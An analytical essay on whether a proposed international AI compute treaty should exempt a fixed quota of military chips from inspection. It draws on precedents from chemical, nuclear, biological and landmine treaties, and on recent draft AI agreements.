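It would be unfair to judge the one-tonne limit mainly by these failures, including the failure to reveal Syria's hidden bombs, because the treaty's negotiators gave the job of finding hidden sites to challenge inspections and to the members' own intelligence services.

The limit helps once someone has found undeclared production. If inspectors discovered that an army laboratory had been making sarin at an undeclared site, they would not have to argue about whether it was for testing masks, because of the single-facility rule and its one protective exception.

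This defence is strong for production but weaker for stocks. Sites that only use agent need not declare it, so an undeclared stock of a few kilograms might be lawful, though a stock of more than a tonne could not be. The OPCW also tends to treat omissions as errors at first. Under its 2020 guidance, inspectors who found unreported work on the new Schedule 1 chemicals at a declared facility would ask the state to correct its declaration and keep the file open until it did.

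The limit also makes cheating harder. A government that wants an arsenal has to build and supply a separate secret plant instead of enlarging its declared laboratory, and this involves more people and paperwork. In Syria, former weapons experts and tens of thousands of pages of documents helped to expose the programme, but only after the government had fallen.

A compute quota could lose much of this benefit. An unknown store of nerve agent is suspicious because the OPCW already knows where a state is allowed to make it. If an AI agreement let states keep the locations of their excluded chips secret, inspectors who found an undeclared data centre could not tell from its location alone whether it was a violation or part of the quota.

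## 1972 to 2026: exempted quantities in nuclear, biological and landmine treaties

Other arms treaties also let states keep some of what they restrict. Their drafters also had to choose between setting a numerical limit and asking each state to justify what it holds, and they chose differently from the chemical negotiators. One nuclear rule does neither, letting a state remove any amount of material from inspection for military use as long as it reports how much.

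### One kilogram outside nuclear inspection

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons. The non-nuclear members must accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that they have not diverted nuclear material to bombs. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the standard terms, which cover all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

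Under paragraph 37, a state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram in total of special fissionable material (here, plutonium and enriched uranium). The IAEA must agree, and the state does not have to give a reason. Much larger limits apply to natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium, which need far more work before anyone could use them in a weapon.

Unlike the chemical limit, the one-kilogram limit takes account of how dangerous the material is. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts according to its enrichment, the share of it that is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction:

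- at 20 per cent or more, counted weight = weight × enrichment
- below 20 per cent, counted weight = weight × 5 × enrichment².

At exactly 20 per cent, both formulas count a kilogram of uranium as 0.2 kilograms, so a state gains nothing by staying just under that level. At 5 per cent, a common level for power-station fuel, a kilogram counts as 0.0125 kilograms, so a state could exempt 80 kilograms.

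The IAEA's safeguards glossary separately defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", after allowing for losses in processing. That is roughly enough for one bomb. The table compares it with the exemption.

| Material | Most that a state can exempt | One significant quantity | Exemption as a share |
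| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 12.5% |
| Uranium at 90% enrichment | 1.1 kg, containing 1 kg of uranium-235 | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 4% |
| Uranium at 5% enrichment | 80 kg, containing 4 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 5% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |

The first three rows are alternatives, because the one kilogram covers plutonium and enriched uranium together. A state could therefore exempt at most an eighth of a significant quantity of plutonium, but a full significant quantity of natural uranium or thorium. The difference is reasonable because the IAEA estimates that a state with every necessary plant would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, but 3 to 12 months if it started from natural uranium or thorium. Safeguards apply again if the state processes or stores exempted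 material together with inspected material.

Many states must still tell the IAEA the quantity, use and location of anything they exempt under paragraph 37. This requirement comes from the additional protocol they have accepted, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The IAEA therefore knows where the exempted kilogram is supposed to be, even though it no longer inspects it.

The significant quantity is harder to defend. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium for the same purpose, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is short of money, so any change is a political fight among its members. Moore concludes that there is arguably a "hole" in the system if a state can make a weapon from less than the official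 amount. The exemption is less sensitive to this error, because one kilogram of plutonium is only a quarter of even the American figure.

### Submarine fuel: no ceiling, but a report

One kilogram of highly enriched uranium would be too little for a navy to use. British and American submarines run on this fuel, and if one reactor contained 200 kilograms of uranium-235, it would hold eight times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity.

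A state without nuclear weapons may lawfully run such a reactor, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives rather than every military use of nuclear energy. The difficulty is inspection. Inspectors cannot board a submarine on patrol, and navies keep their reactor designs secret. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 therefore lets a state use material without safeguards in a military activity that the treaty does not ban. It works in four steps:

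1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep that material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make nuclear explosives from the material in the meantime.
2. The state and the IAEA agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
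4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". There is no ceiling on the amount a state withdraws, and the state need not show that its navy requires that much.

The safeguards exemption for naval reactor fuel is the closest existing rule to an exemption for military compute, because it also excludes a lawful activity from inspection and could also hide a breach, such as diverting the fuel to a bomb. A compute quota would also limit the exempt amount. Paragraph 37 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement sets such a limit for nuclear material, but the amount it exempts is far too small to fuel a navy.

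The reported total is useful because the material normally starts out in the inspected system. The IAEA can measure it on the way to the navy and again when the spent fuel comes back, perhaps 30 years later. Suppose a state withdraws 200 kilograms of uranium-235 and returns 110. The reactor should have consumed the other 90. To check that, inspectors would need to know how hard the reactor had run, which depends on how far and how fast the submarine travelled, and a navy would also want to keep that secret. A state could try to keep a few kilograms and report them as consumed, much as a chemical laboratory could overstate how much agent it had used up in tests.

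Paragraph 14 also does not cover the largest military programmes. The five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons accept safeguards only at facilities the IAEA selects from lists they provide, so they need no exemption for their submarines.

### Australia's arrangement in late 2026

In September 2021, Australia announced that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, in a partnership called AUKUS. At the time, no state had completed an arrangement under paragraph 14. Australia plans to replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones carrying conventional weapons.

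On 11 June 2026, nearly five years later, the three partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors that the two sides were still negotiating an Article 14 arrangement, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). (Article 14 is the paragraph's number in Australia's own safeguards agreement.) Officials had met in Australia in March. The talks covered how to treat the new sites and how to draw the material balance area, the zone in which the IAEA adds up what enters and leaves. The Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *IAEA Board of Governors 2026* (2026) records that the Board took up naval propulsion again on 18 November, with separate agenda items for Australia, Brazil and South Korea.

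According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, a trilateral agreement in force since 17 January 2025 bars Britain and the United States from transferring nuclear material and equipment, including submarine fuel, to Australia until it has an arrangement with the IAEA. The IAEA therefore has more influence over the terms now than it would if the submarines were already at sea. Meanwhile, its inspectors have visited relevant places in Australia and taken environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work.

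The partners promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm, at every stage of a submarine's life, that Australia has diverted no declared material and has no undeclared material or activities. That is much more than paragraph 14 requires, but the promise comes from the governments that want the submarines. It is more credible because Britain and the United States intend to supply the reactors as sealed units that never need refuelling, so Australia would have no reason to open one. A missing reactor would also be hard to explain, because the submarine could not sail without it.

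China has repeatedly had the Board debate the transfer, arguing that nuclear-weapon states would be handing weapons-grade uranium to a state that has promised never to have nuclear weapons. In a reply that June, the partners said that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval propulsion and that Article 14 exists to deal with it, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. The IAEA's glossary supports them, since it gives naval propulsion as its example of an activity Article 14 covers. That does not make the exemption safe, because the drafters may have permitted something they should have limited.

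Critics also worry about what other countries will ask for. A commentary in InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian arrangements will set precedents for every later applicant, and names Japan and South Korea as possible ones. South Korea later formally told the IAEA, in September 2026, that it wanted to begin consultations on its own Article 14 arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

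Brazil's case is harder than Australia's because Brazil enriches its own uranium and is developing its own reactor, so it cannot rely on a sealed unit from abroad. According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Brazil is negotiating special procedures with the IAEA and the agency through which Brazil and Argentina check each other's nuclear material. If the IAEA accepts looser terms for Brazil because the technology is different, later applicants will want those terms.

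### Biological agents: a justification and no number

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful ...". The treaty sets no numerical limit, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has both a similar test of need and a one-tonne limit.

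The Biological Weapons Convention sets no numerical limit on stocks, for good reason. Bacteria multiply, so a laboratory that lawfully keeps a small sample can later grow a large stock from it. A limit on the amount in store would reveal little about how much a state could have within weeks. But the treaty has no inspectorate to make up for the missing limit. Its members have agreed to exchange information every year, including descriptions of their biodefence programmes, but many do not take part.

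A dispute over three American projects showed how little the test can settle. In September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in The New York Times that the United States had been doing secret biodefence work. The Central Intelligence Agency had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and tested it, without live agent, to learn how well it would spread its contents. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed, and had used it to make a harmless substitute. The Pentagon also planned to produce a modified form of anthrax to test the American vaccine.

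American officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. They argued that a government cannot protect people against a weapon it does not understand, and that the amounts were small. Critics answered that Article I separately bans weapons and equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and that this ban has no exception for protection. They added that if a state may build a bomb to study it, any government caught with one can claim it was built for study. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the bomb project was allowed.

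Both sides had reasonable arguments, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the United States has a veto there. The United States had also left the projects out of the treaty's yearly information exchange. In July 2001, a few weeks before the newspaper report, it had rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits, partly because it thought these would endanger biodefence secrets.

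A numerical limit would not have helped much. The bomb held no live agent and the factory made a harmless product, so both would have counted as zero. The dispute was over what the government was learning to do. Openness would have helped more, since other governments would have had less reason to suspect a project the United States had described to them from the start.

### Landmines: as few as possible

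The Mine Ban Convention, in force since 1999, prohibits anti-personnel mines and requires members to destroy their stocks. But deminers need real mines to test detectors and practise clearance, so Article 3 lets a state keep the "minimum number absolutely necessary" for developing and teaching those skills. During the negotiations, several governments said this meant hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but the treaty sets no figure.

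Some members interpreted the minimum generously. Croatia at first planned to keep 17,500 mines, Thailand about 15,600 and Spain 10,000. Other members kept none, which made it hard to argue that every army needed thousands.

Unlike the biological treaty, the Mine Ban Convention requires states to report the types and quantities of mines they have retained each year. These reports are public, and Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, compared them country by country. Within a few years, Croatia had reduced its figure to 7,000, Thailand to about 5,000 and Spain to 4,000. In 2006, Landmine Monitor counted about 227,000 mines kept by 69 states, an average of roughly 3,300 each.

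Many states also reported the same number of mines year after year, so they were apparently not using any up in training. A state that uses none of its 5,000 mines in five years may need a few for testing detectors, but hardly all 5,000. In 2005 the members adopted a longer reporting form on which states could explain what they had used their mines for and what they planned to do with the rest. The extra questions were voluntary, so a state without a good answer could skip them.

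Publication was probably not the only cause of the reductions. Live mines cost money to guard, and trainers can do some of their work with disarmed ones. But no inspector or ceiling forced these countries to cut their numbers. The published numbers let campaigners and other governments ask why one army needed several times as many mines as another.

Such an exemption can have little military value, even when a state uses it generously. Finland joined the landmine treaty in 2012, destroyed more than a million mines and kept about 16,000 for training, one of the largest retained stocks. It left the treaty in January 2026, citing the threat from Russia. It could not rebuild its old defences from the mines it had kept, which were about 1.6 per cent of the number it had destroyed.

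### What a fixed number gains and loses

To pass a test of need, a state has to explain its work. A mine-clearance school can do this easily because its training is not secret, but a laboratory that studies enemy weapons would reveal secrets if it explained its work fully. A fixed quantity avoids this problem because the state does not have to justify it. The IAEA, for example, does not ask why a state wants to exempt its kilogram.

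A numerical limit also makes a violation easier to recognise. A state with 1.2 kilograms of exempted plutonium has exceeded its allowance, whatever its reasons. Croatia, by contrast, could argue that both 17,500 mines and 7,000 were the minimum it needed, and other governments could only disagree.

The drawback of a common ceiling is that it has to satisfy the member with the greatest need, so it allows members with smaller needs more than they require. In a hypothetical mine treaty with 160 members, 16 might need 5,000 mines each and the other 144 might need 500 each. A perfectly applied test of need would let them keep 152,000 mines in total. A ceiling of 5,000 for everyone would allow 800,000, more than five times as many. Some states would stay well below the ceiling, but a government that wanted extra mines would no longer have to justify them.

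Numbers are also hard to change. Paragraph 37 lets the IAEA's Board raise the exempted amounts for all states but gives it no power to lower them. This does little harm with plutonium, because a kilogram is about as dangerous now as it was in 1972. It would be a more serious defect in a limit on computer chips, which become more powerful every few years.

A treaty can combine a numerical limit with a test of need, as the chemical treaty does, but someone still has to apply the test. The public did much of this for landmines because it could see the figures. The figures for Schedule 1 chemicals are confidential, so the one-tonne ceiling probably restrains a state's stock more than the duty to justify it does. The more a state keeps secret about a military programme, the more an agreement has to depend on a numerical limit and some way to count what the state holds.

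## 2023 to 2026: military computing in proposed AI agreements

Since 2023, researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit AI by limiting compute. The most detailed drafts do not let armed forces keep a large stock of AI chips without inspection. At most, they allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites.

### The drafts and their limits

A 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. The ban covers military as well as civilian systems, so an army would have to give up any such system it already had. States would report the size and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips and promise to negotiate rules for outside investigators later.

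The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a much more detailed text. MIRI wants states to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The ban would start at 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models.

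Many existing models already exceed the main limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Unlike the 2023 draft, the MIRI agreement would let states keep running such models, so an army could still use its existing AI but could not train a much larger successor.

The agreement also applies to hardware. A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task, or are in machines connected by network links above a set speed. States would have 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility and register its location and chips, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

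A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft treaty has the same thresholds and cluster size but gives inspections to a new international agency.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a post published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose an inspectorate but no limit for it to enforce. They use the OPCW as their model, especially for its work with industry.

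| Proposal | Training limit | Who inspects | Military chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 draft treaty | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | States report on themselves, with outside investigation to be negotiated | Same ban as for civilians |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10^24, approval above 10^22 | The United States and China, with a joint technical body | Inspected, more gently at sensitive sites |
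| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Ban above 10^24, reporting above 10^22 | A new agency with a 15-member council | Inspected, with methods that depend on sensitivity |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | None set | A new inspectorate | Not mentioned |

### What armed forces would have to accept

To train a model with 10^23 FLOP under the MIRI agreement, the US Department of Defense would first have to give the joint technical body all its training code and supervised access to its training data. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. Either side could refuse, so each country could block such a run by the other's military.

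The agreement would give secrets some protection. The body could review the code and data on site, but it would have to log access to the data, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Scher and colleagues include classified data among the material these rules should protect, but the rules cannot stop inspectors from remembering classified documents they have read.

The technical body would also have to pass everything it received, including the registers of chip clusters, to the United States and China. Each government would therefore know the location and size of the other's declared military data centres. A defence ministry would probably prefer the approach in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, where the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation.

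Article VII contains the MIRI agreement's main concession to armed forces. At facilities sensitive for national security, the technical body could use more automated monitoring, give foreign inspectors less physical access and apply stricter security rules to their visits. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They also point out that a military data centre could exceed 16 H100-equivalents while doing work unrelated to AI. They would still require enough checking to show that the site was not being used for anything dangerous.

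The same article requires states to switch off AI hardware if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance about its use, and it makes no exception for the military. A defence ministry could therefore ask for less intrusive methods only where those methods gave inspectors sufficient assurance.

Scher and colleagues recognise that unequal inspection might seem unfair and make the agreement harder to accept. The United States and China would run the agreement and would probably have many of the sensitive sites. Smaller countries could reasonably suspect them of writing the more lenient rules for themselves.

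Either the United States or China could also block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because an inspection would need the consensus of the agreement's governing council and they would be its only initial members. The chemical treaty gives no single member such a veto, and neither does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which would let a majority of its agency's council approve a challenge inspection.

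### Military sites and automatic inspections

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want governments to have a smaller role in starting inspections. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties among many countries used an institution's inspectors in about 47 per cent of cases. They conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate.

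Its staff would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports, cloud computing and data volunteered by operators. They would visit the most important sites routinely and others when something looked unusual. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another. Reluctance to do so has kept members of the Chemical Weapons Convention from ever requesting such an inspection.

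Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not say how the system would treat military chips, and it could not easily exempt them. A large military data centre uses a lot of electricity and could trigger an inspection. To prevent this, the state would have to tell the inspectorate the addresses of exempt sites. If it kept them secret, inspectors would either keep arriving at those sites or have to accept the government's word that an anomaly was military. A government breaking the agreement could give the same explanation.

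### Exemptions for hardware that can do little

The MIRI agreement lets clusters below its 16-chip threshold stay outside declared facilities, whether a university, a company or an army owns them. A banned training run on a cluster of that size would take about two years.

This exemption resembles the chemical treaty's exemption for laboratories that make under 100 grams a year, except that those laboratories' output counts towards the national tonne, whereas the agreement sets no national limit on compute. A state with 1,000 separate sites of 15 H100-equivalents each would have 15,000 outside declared facilities. The agreement would forbid states from splitting up larger clusters to evade the rule, networking small ones into a covered cluster or using them for banned training. States would also have to make reasonable efforts to monitor chip sales.

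The definition could also cover equipment that its drafters probably did not have in mind. If an army kept 2,000 drones in one depot, each with an AI chip one-hundredth as fast as an H100, the depot would hold 20 H100-equivalents and, on a literal reading, count as a covered chip cluster. Scher and colleagues leave a more precise definition of AI chips to an annex, which would have to settle such cases.

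Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also base exclusions on what hardware can do. They would exclude computing facilities whose number and type of chips could not support a large training run. Operators of the remaining sites would account for how chip time was used and show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a violation.

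Under this method, an army could keep a few computing jobs secret, but not a whole data centre. If an H100 runs at 40 per cent of its peak rate, a 10^24 FLOP training run takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, so its operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out such a run.

Even small sites may be hard to exclude. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to get better at distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each might then do the work of one with 100,000. If that cost 30 per cent more, a government determined to cheat could still afford it.

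The MIRI agreement also has an exemption that is closer to the chemical rule. The technical body could allow training above the 10^24 limit, under its supervision, for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Military work is not among the examples, so it could qualify only as another activity that the body's director considered safe, and the United States or China could veto that decision.

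### The quota as a new construction

Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for challenge inspections and for settling disputes, and as a precedent for their withdrawal clause, but they do not use its one-tonne limit. Neither their agreement nor the 2023 draft limits how many military chips a country may keep outside inspection.

A compute quota would therefore be adapted from the chemical rule, keeping the fixed national amount, the same for every state, but not the routine inspections that come with it. The MIRI agreement addresses military secrecy by varying the inspections rather than by setting a quota, so it is better evidence of the problem than of support for a quota.

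### The case against any exemption

The chemical treaty can allow dangerous material for a good purpose because nerve agent used to test a mask normally harms nobody outside the laboratory. Scher and colleagues believe superintelligence is different because nobody knows how to make it safe and building it anywhere would threaten everyone. An army that built it to defend its country would create the same danger as a company that built it for profit.

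They also argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's total. Inspecting 99 per cent of chips would not be enough if the other 1 per cent could train a forbidden system. They estimate that 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, assuming the chips run at half their peak rate and use less precise arithmetic, which doubles their speed. At the 2025 price, these chips would cost about $31 million, a small purchase for a large defence ministry.

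Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. An exemption would add to that suspicion by making some uninspected chips lawful. It would also keep inspectors out of military facilities, which foreign intelligence services find particularly hard to see into.

A military exemption could also help civilian developers evade the training limit. A company could seek a defence contract and do the training on exempt chips. The agreement would still forbid this, but inspectors could not routinely check for it.

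Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring military data centres could create security risks, but they think the danger from AI would usually outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring.

These arguments are strong against letting an army keep tens of thousands of chips uninspected, but much weaker against letting it keep a few dozen. Scher and colleagues accept small unmonitored clusters because a banned training run on one would take so long, so they could hardly object that a military allowance of 16 H100-equivalents is dangerous. But armed forces would gain very little from that allowance, since the agreement already permits small unmonitored clusters. It is harder to say whether any allowance would be large enough to be useful to an army and still small enough to be safe.

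### The case for an exemption

The main argument for an exemption is that the major powers would not sign without one. An agreement that inspected every military chip would do little good if the countries with most of the chips stayed out. Scher and colleagues concede part of this, writing that countries with substantial military resources will join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests.

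The history of arms control gives this argument mixed support. Major powers have accepted inspection of sensitive military work before. The Soviet Union dropped its early opposition to foreign inspection of protective work, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The protective work that states opened to inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention was a small part of what their armed forces did. An AI agreement could require access to computers that an army uses for intelligence, planning and weapons design. Submarine reactors are a closer comparison, and negotiators allowed states to exempt the reactors' fuel from nuclear inspection.

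How worried governments are about AI also matters. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe the risk of human extinction is even 10 per cent. Leaders who believed that might well let inspectors into military data centres, since the alternative would seem far worse. Less worried leaders would be more likely to insist on a military exemption, but also less likely to accept a strict training limit at all.

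### Protecting secrets without an exemption

States would have less reason to demand an exemption if inspectors could check military chips without learning military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report published in Oxford in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues design their verification methods to address this problem. They assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties might have to cover even very sensitive uses.

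They conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data centres verifiable. Their basic method is to check private computing records in a neutral, jointly secured data centre, so that the other side learns only whether the computing followed the rules. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons. They rate such rules as verifiable only to a very limited extent today and to a limited extent after five years of work, partly because weapons move around and states are secretive about them.

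Harack and colleagues also recommend research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor but the owner could move to an undisclosed location. An army could keep the location secret from its enemies while inspectors still had evidence about the chips. This would be nearly the reverse of an exemption from inspection.

States could also negotiate a delay between military computing and its inspection. An inspector who learned in December about an operation planned in June would be less of a threat to it. But 1,000 chips could finish a banned training run in under two weeks, so with a delay of several months, inspectors might discover a violation only after the model was in use.

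A simpler measure is to keep AI chips away from other military secrets. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, and Harack and colleagues advise states not to put them near equipment such as cutting-edge weapons. Inspectors could then visit the chips without passing through a secret base. Armed forces might resist, because a guarded base is a natural place to keep valuable computers.

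An agreement can also leave out most classified computing. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips rather than data centres in general, and cite an estimate that AI accounts for less than a fifth of data centres' power consumption. A building that runs a government's classified email but contains no AI chips would not need regular inspection. This approach will exclude less military computing as armed forces use AI for more of their work.

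### What governments have agreed to

Governments have excluded military AI even from binding rules that are much less intrusive than these proposals. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence. Neither limits how much computing can be used for the purposes it excludes.

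These examples support the view that states will demand an exemption, though the European Union also had a legal reason, since its treaties leave national security to its members. Governments also gave up little by accepting the exclusions, because neither text was meant to stop states from secretly building a dangerous system. An unlimited military exclusion would defeat the purpose of a treaty with that aim.

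Governments have dealt with military AI more directly in voluntary commitments. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. It calls for testing, staff training and the ability to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways, but it does not limit how much computing power armed forces may have.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues suggest building on this in stages. The two governments could start by promising not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later, they could confidentially exchange information each year about their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware that runs them and the location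 and capacity of data centres.

The proposal does not specify whether these exchanges would include military systems. If they did, each government would get an estimate of the other's military computing before either had agreed to a limit or admitted inspectors. Negotiators would need such estimates to judge whether a proposed quota was close to what armed forces already used. They would also have to decide how far to trust the estimates, because each government would be reporting on itself.

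## Setting a national limit for excluded military compute

A drafter who wanted to adapt the one-tonne limit to AI chips could start from the chemical treaty's tests of purpose, need, amount held and amount acquired. A clause on that model might read:

1. A state may keep AI chips outside routine inspection only for listed military purposes, and may not use them for any training run that the agreement prohibits.
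2. The state must limit the types and numbers of these chips strictly to what those purposes justify.
3. Their combined capacity may never exceed Q H100-equivalents.
4. The limit covers every such chip that the state controls or uses, whoever owns it and wherever it is.
5. A chip stops counting only when the state places it under inspection or destroys it in front of inspectors.
6. A state may not lend excluded capacity to another state, either by shipping chips or by giving remote access.

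Clause 2 would have little effect on secret work, so most of the restraint would have to come from the number in clause 3.

Clause 4 is necessary because armed forces and spy agencies often rent their computing. American intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. A limit that covered only government-owned chips would miss most of the chips running those models.

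Clause 5 replaces the annual limit on acquiring chemicals. Without this clause, a state could buy 10,000 new chips every year, move the old ones to a warehouse and count only the new ones. Clause 6 is harder to write than the chemical rule on transfers, because a state can use an ally's chips over a network without moving anything across a border.

### What to count

The simplest unit is the chip. Inspectors can count chips by eye, but a state with a limit of 10,000 would buy the fastest ones. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 10,000 of them would equal about 23,000 H100s. Manufacturers could also put several processors in one package and sell it as a single chip.

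H100-equivalents adjust for chip speed, but speed depends on the number format, so the drafters have to choose which format to count. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit formats. Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the two methods usually agree. But a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits and ran no faster at 8 would count as one H100-equivalent under the draft treaty and half of one in Epoch AI's data. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by designing a chip that was slow in the format the treaty counted and fast in the one the army used. The draft treaty also has an alternative measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits, but this prevents the problem only if inspectors apply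 it to the format that gives the highest result.

Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a lot for running large models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much work running agents as a year earlier. A defence ministry that mainly wanted to run models could get more out of its quota by filling it with chips that had unusually good memory.

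Electrical power is easy to meter, but a given amount supports more computing every year. OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this capacity supported 103,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents respectively. The power needed for one H100-equivalent therefore fell from roughly 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. A national cap of 19 megawatts would have allowed 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and about 17,000 two years later. Power works better as a physical cap on a single site than as a national limit.

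FLOP per year is the unit closest to what an AI agreement is meant to control, since the proposed training limits are also in FLOP. But measuring it would require metering every chip, which is what a state excludes chips to avoid, so the figure would be the state's own claim. A state could also try to understate the figure by using lower-precision numbers and counting each operation as a fraction of a full one. The draft treaty prevents this by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

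H100-equivalents are probably the best unit for the ceiling. An annex could assign each chip model a value, so inspectors would not have to argue about number formats on site.

### From chips to operations per year

The chemical treaty needs separate limits on holding and acquiring because a laboratory can use up a tonne of agent and make another. With chips, a limit on holdings also limits how much a state can compute in a year:

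FLOP per year = chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds in a year.

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that real work achieves. For 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent,

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Even at 100 per cent, the total would be 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the quota with thresholds in laws and proposals, and with the largest known training run as of mid-2026, which Epoch AI estimates used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

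| Threshold | FLOP | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents | Quota that would need a full year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval required, in the proposal by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 42 minutes | Less than 1 |
| Ban, in the same proposal | 10^24 | 2.9 days | 80 |
| The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk | 10^25 | 29 days | 800 |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies | 10^26 | 9.6 months | 8,000 |
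| Largest known training run (xAI's Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 40,000 |

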